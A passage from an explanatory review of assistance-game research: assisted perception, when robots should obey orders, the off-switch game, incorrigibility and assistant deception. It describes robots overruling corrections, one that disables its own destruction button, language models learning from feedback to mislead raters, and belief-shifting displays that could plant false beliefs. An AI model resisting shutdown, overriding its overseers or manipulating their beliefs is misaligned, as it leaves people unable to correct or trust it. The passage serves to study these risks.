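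The assistant could often avoid this choice by waiting for a pause. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* also describes a 65-participant experiment in which an assistant that took account of the programmer's current state reached 90% preference, compared with 47% for a persistent version. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes an assistant that times its messages to fit what the programmer is doing, because interruptions are more disruptive when mental load is high. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests how well AI agents use a fixed budget of the user's attention over a whole task, and treats some questions as more of a burden than others.

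In the MindHelper tests, Zhang and colleagues apply a stricter rule. The robot leaves a false belief alone until the belief blocks what the person is doing, and then takes the smallest action that helps. Waiting also gives the robot more evidence, since someone who opens the cupboard and takes out the coffee never needed help. The rule suits mistakes that do little harm and are easy to reverse. It would fail in the hospital example, because Alice's false belief doesn't stop her from writing the prescription, and the harm comes afterwards.

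### Changing what the person sees

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, leave people's actions alone and change the information they act on. The assistant chooses the observation that would bring the person's belief closest to its own:

observation = argmin KL( assistant's belief ‖ person's belief after the observation )

The assistant doesn't need to know the person's goal while it is helping, because an accurate picture of the world is useful for most goals. But it needs a model of how the person turns what they see into a belief. If it doesn't have one, it learns one from earlier attempts by asking after each what the person was trying to do and working out what they must have believed.

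Twelve people tried the method in four tasks. In a racing game with a delayed picture, players noticed the delay but steered as if there were none. The assistant replaced the delayed images with predictions of the current ones, and people drove much better (p < 0.001). In another task, people navigated a grid using messages about nearby objects, but their maps left out some of the objects. The assistant learned to mention objects that were on the map and appeared in only one place, and people reached their goals faster.

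In Lunar Lander, people kept the craft more level when the assistant exaggerated the tilt indicator by an amount that varied between players (p < 0.05). The gain was smaller when people had to recognise handwritten digits from one row of pixels at a time. They were right 74.2% of the time when the assistant chose the rows and 71.7% when the rows came in random order.

Reddy and colleagues couldn't measure what these people believed, so they don't know whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvement. A player who sees an exaggerated tilt may simply react sooner to a larger movement. In simulations, where the researchers could measure beliefs, the method made them more accurate and raised the share of simulated users who found their way through a house from 73% to 100%.

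If the assistant's model of someone's perception is wrong, its help can mislead them. An indicator that shows a 10-degree tilt as 20 degrees corrects the error of a player who sees angles as half their true size, but a player who reads it accurately will think the craft is tilting twice as far as it is. Players who learn that the indicator exaggerates may also start to discount it.

Replacing people's actions takes more control away from them. The earlier Lunar Lander assistant, which corrected players' key presses, had to know what they expected each key to do. If it had misjudged this, it could have carried out a manoeuvre the player didn't intend. Replacing an action can also leave the false belief in place. If the robot always fetches the tea without explaining why, the person will go to the wrong place whenever the robot isn't there.

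### When to obey an order

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the action that best satisfies them. The "autonomy advantage" is the average reward it gains over simply obeying:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(order)]

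E stands for the average over everything the robot is unsure about. If the robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of what it has learned, Δ is never negative. The person's orders contain random slips, which the robot can average out over time. But it can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. If the person is not perfectly rational, even the best possible robot will sometimes disobey.

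The robot can do worse than a blindly obedient one if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a person who usually prefers short routes tells the robot to go the long way round because the floor is wet. If the robot's model includes only distance, it will probably treat the order as a mistake and take the short way. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little, while those with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still learned to outperform a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

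They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. A robot that looks for the preferences that best explain a single order should nearly always find some that make the order the right choice. So the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it can explain each one separately. If it often can't, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were.

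A robot of this kind also acts the same way whatever β it assumes, because a different β only rescales the preferences it infers. If a robot combines the orders with a prior, a wrong β can change what it does. Neither robot can average out a person's false belief, because every order based on that belief contains the same error.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot that wants to help someone should let them switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, and switching off is worth 0. The robot is unsure about U. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the robot should wait when

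Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0) > 0

A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when it is good for them, so waiting for their decision is never worse than acting. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for them.

Suppose the robot wants to overrule the person, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that doing so is worth 1 to them and a 20% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is worth 0.8. If the person is noisily rational with β = 3, they decide correctly 95% of the time, and waiting is worth 0.75. With β = 1, they decide correctly only 73% of the time, and waiting is worth 0.53, so the robot does better by acting without permission.

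When the two stakes are equal, as they are here, the robot gains from waiting only if the person is more likely to be right than it is. At 80% certainty, this requires a β above 1.39, and at 99% a β above 4.6. (Both papers define β the other way round, so that a higher value means a less rational person.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give the condition for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

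Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is less certain, or if the person's decisions depend more closely on what is good for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any distribution of U and any kind of irrationality, on the grounds that normal distributions and noisy rationality are typically unrealistic.

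Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not defer to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The car is fairly certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing so. But designers can't make robots deferential just by making them very unsure of what people want, because such robots would also be bad at choosing which actions to propose.

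With the same numbers, a robot can dismiss a sound correction. Suppose the person switches off a robot that was 80% sure its action was good. If the robot assumes β is 3, its probability that the action was good falls to 17%. If it assumes β is 1, the probability falls only to 60%, and the robot attributes the correction to a slip. A robot that was 99% sure beforehand would still be 83% sure with a β of 3.

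A robot that assumes people share its beliefs can mistake its own error for theirs. For example, a robot with an outdated map sees people going to places that look wrong, concludes that they are unreliable, and then discounts their attempts to correct it.

A correction may also fit more than one goal, like the first block in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example. The correction's timing may help the robot tell which goal the person has. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that a robot could infer a person's goal better from the start of a physical correction if it considered when the person stepped in. Timing did little to make the robot's final estimate more precise. In the team's earlier work, people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

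### When each side knows something different

The person in the off-switch game knows what the robot's action is worth to them, but someone who missed the swap doesn't. They may stop the robot when it goes to the drawer for their tea, because they think the tea is in the cupboard. Waiting for their approval is useful only if the robot first tells them about the swap.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a robot and a person know different things, it can be best for the robot not to wait for the person's decision, even if the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely,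 and not running the code is worth 0.

| Computer | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. This raises the average to 1.75, since running old code on the wrong version does little harm.

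If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person would run only code that matched the computer, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, it can leave the decision entirely to the other. But limited communication can make the best assistant defer less often, and so can giving the person more information.

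### People who want the final say

In all these models, deferring is valuable only if it leads to better results. Critch and Krueger describe a doctor who is confident that a bedridden patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. She expects him to refuse, but the law still requires her to ask for his consent and accept his answer, so she can't slip the drug in with his other medicines. People may want a robot to defer in the same way, even when they know they will sometimes be wrong.

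We can represent this wish by subtracting a penalty h whenever the robot acts without permission. In the numerical case with β = 1, waiting is then better once h exceeds 0.07. The doctor's duty doesn't depend on how confident she is, but a robot that treats the wish as a penalty will still overrule people whenever it expects a large enough benefit, and it may be wrong about the benefit.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a technical reason to prefer a rule. Carey constructs cases in which errors in the robot's reward model remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argues that obedience should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people have verified, rather than on the robot's whole model of what people want. But he also finds problems with simple ways of doing this.

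A strict rule of obedience can also be dangerous. Critch and Krueger point out that many people could suffer or die if an AI system running a city's electricity grid shut the grid down because one person told it to. Heitzig and Potham's robot would make its own exceptions. It eventually obeys ordinary orders, since people couldn't otherwise achieve what they want, and it usually lets people pause it. But it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because it expects that without its help, people would be permanently less able to achieve their goals.

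### Deception

Critch and Krueger call belief inference dual use, partly because a system with a detailed enough model of a person could work out what they would have to see or hear to become convinced of something false. Even a system that could fool only a few people might trick its developers into releasing it too early. The method in *Assisted Perception* could be misused in this way. It searches for the observation that will move a person's belief towards the assistant's own, and the same search would work with a false belief as the target.

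They also worry that a system able to infer beliefs could quickly absorb human knowledge, removing one of the main barriers to its becoming too powerful for people to stop. Language models have since learned a great deal of what people know by training on text, so inferring beliefs from behaviour would mainly add knowledge people haven't written down.

The main reply is that a helpful system also needs to model what people believe, as Bob does to ask Alice a useful question. A system can also learn to deceive without any explicit model of beliefs. In the example from Lang and colleagues, the software assistant could learn from ratings alone to hide failed installations. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which language models learned from human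 feedback to mislead people. A better model of what raters believe might help prevent this.

But Emmons and colleagues also show that even an assistant that shares a person's goals can have reason to hide information from them. One reason is noisy rationality. Suppose a treatment is better than the alternative by either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. A patient with a β of 1 relies on the average advantage of 4 and chooses the treatment 98% of the time. If the assistant tells them the exact figure, they choose it 88% of the time when the advantage is 2 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6. Telling them raises the average loss from wrong choices from 0.07 to 0.13, so the assistant does better to say nothing. But if the patient had a good reason to refuse that the assistant's model left out, the assistant would be hiding information they needed.

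An assistant may also hide something to learn what a person wants or to signal something it knows. If the person can state their preferences, the assistant no longer has an incentive to hide information to learn them. Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception, because someone who knows how the assistant behaves can allow for it and still form well-calibrated beliefs. A person at home is unlikely to know the assistant's behavior that well.

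Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make it harder for those people to achieve their goals. They suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people expect others to do and what the robot predicts they will do. Both papers show that giving an assistant good goals isn't enough to make it honest, but they study idealised models, so they don't show how often real assistants would mislead people.

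A robot needs to know much less about a person's mind to tell them a fact than to choose a display that shifts their belief by the right amount. It can tell someone that the tea has moved if it knows little more than that they were out of the room at the time. Choosing the right display requires predicting how they would respond to every display it could show, which the robot would also need to do to deceive them. A designer who restricts the robot to asking and telling can leave these predictions out of its model, and the person can check what it says about the tea by opening the drawer.
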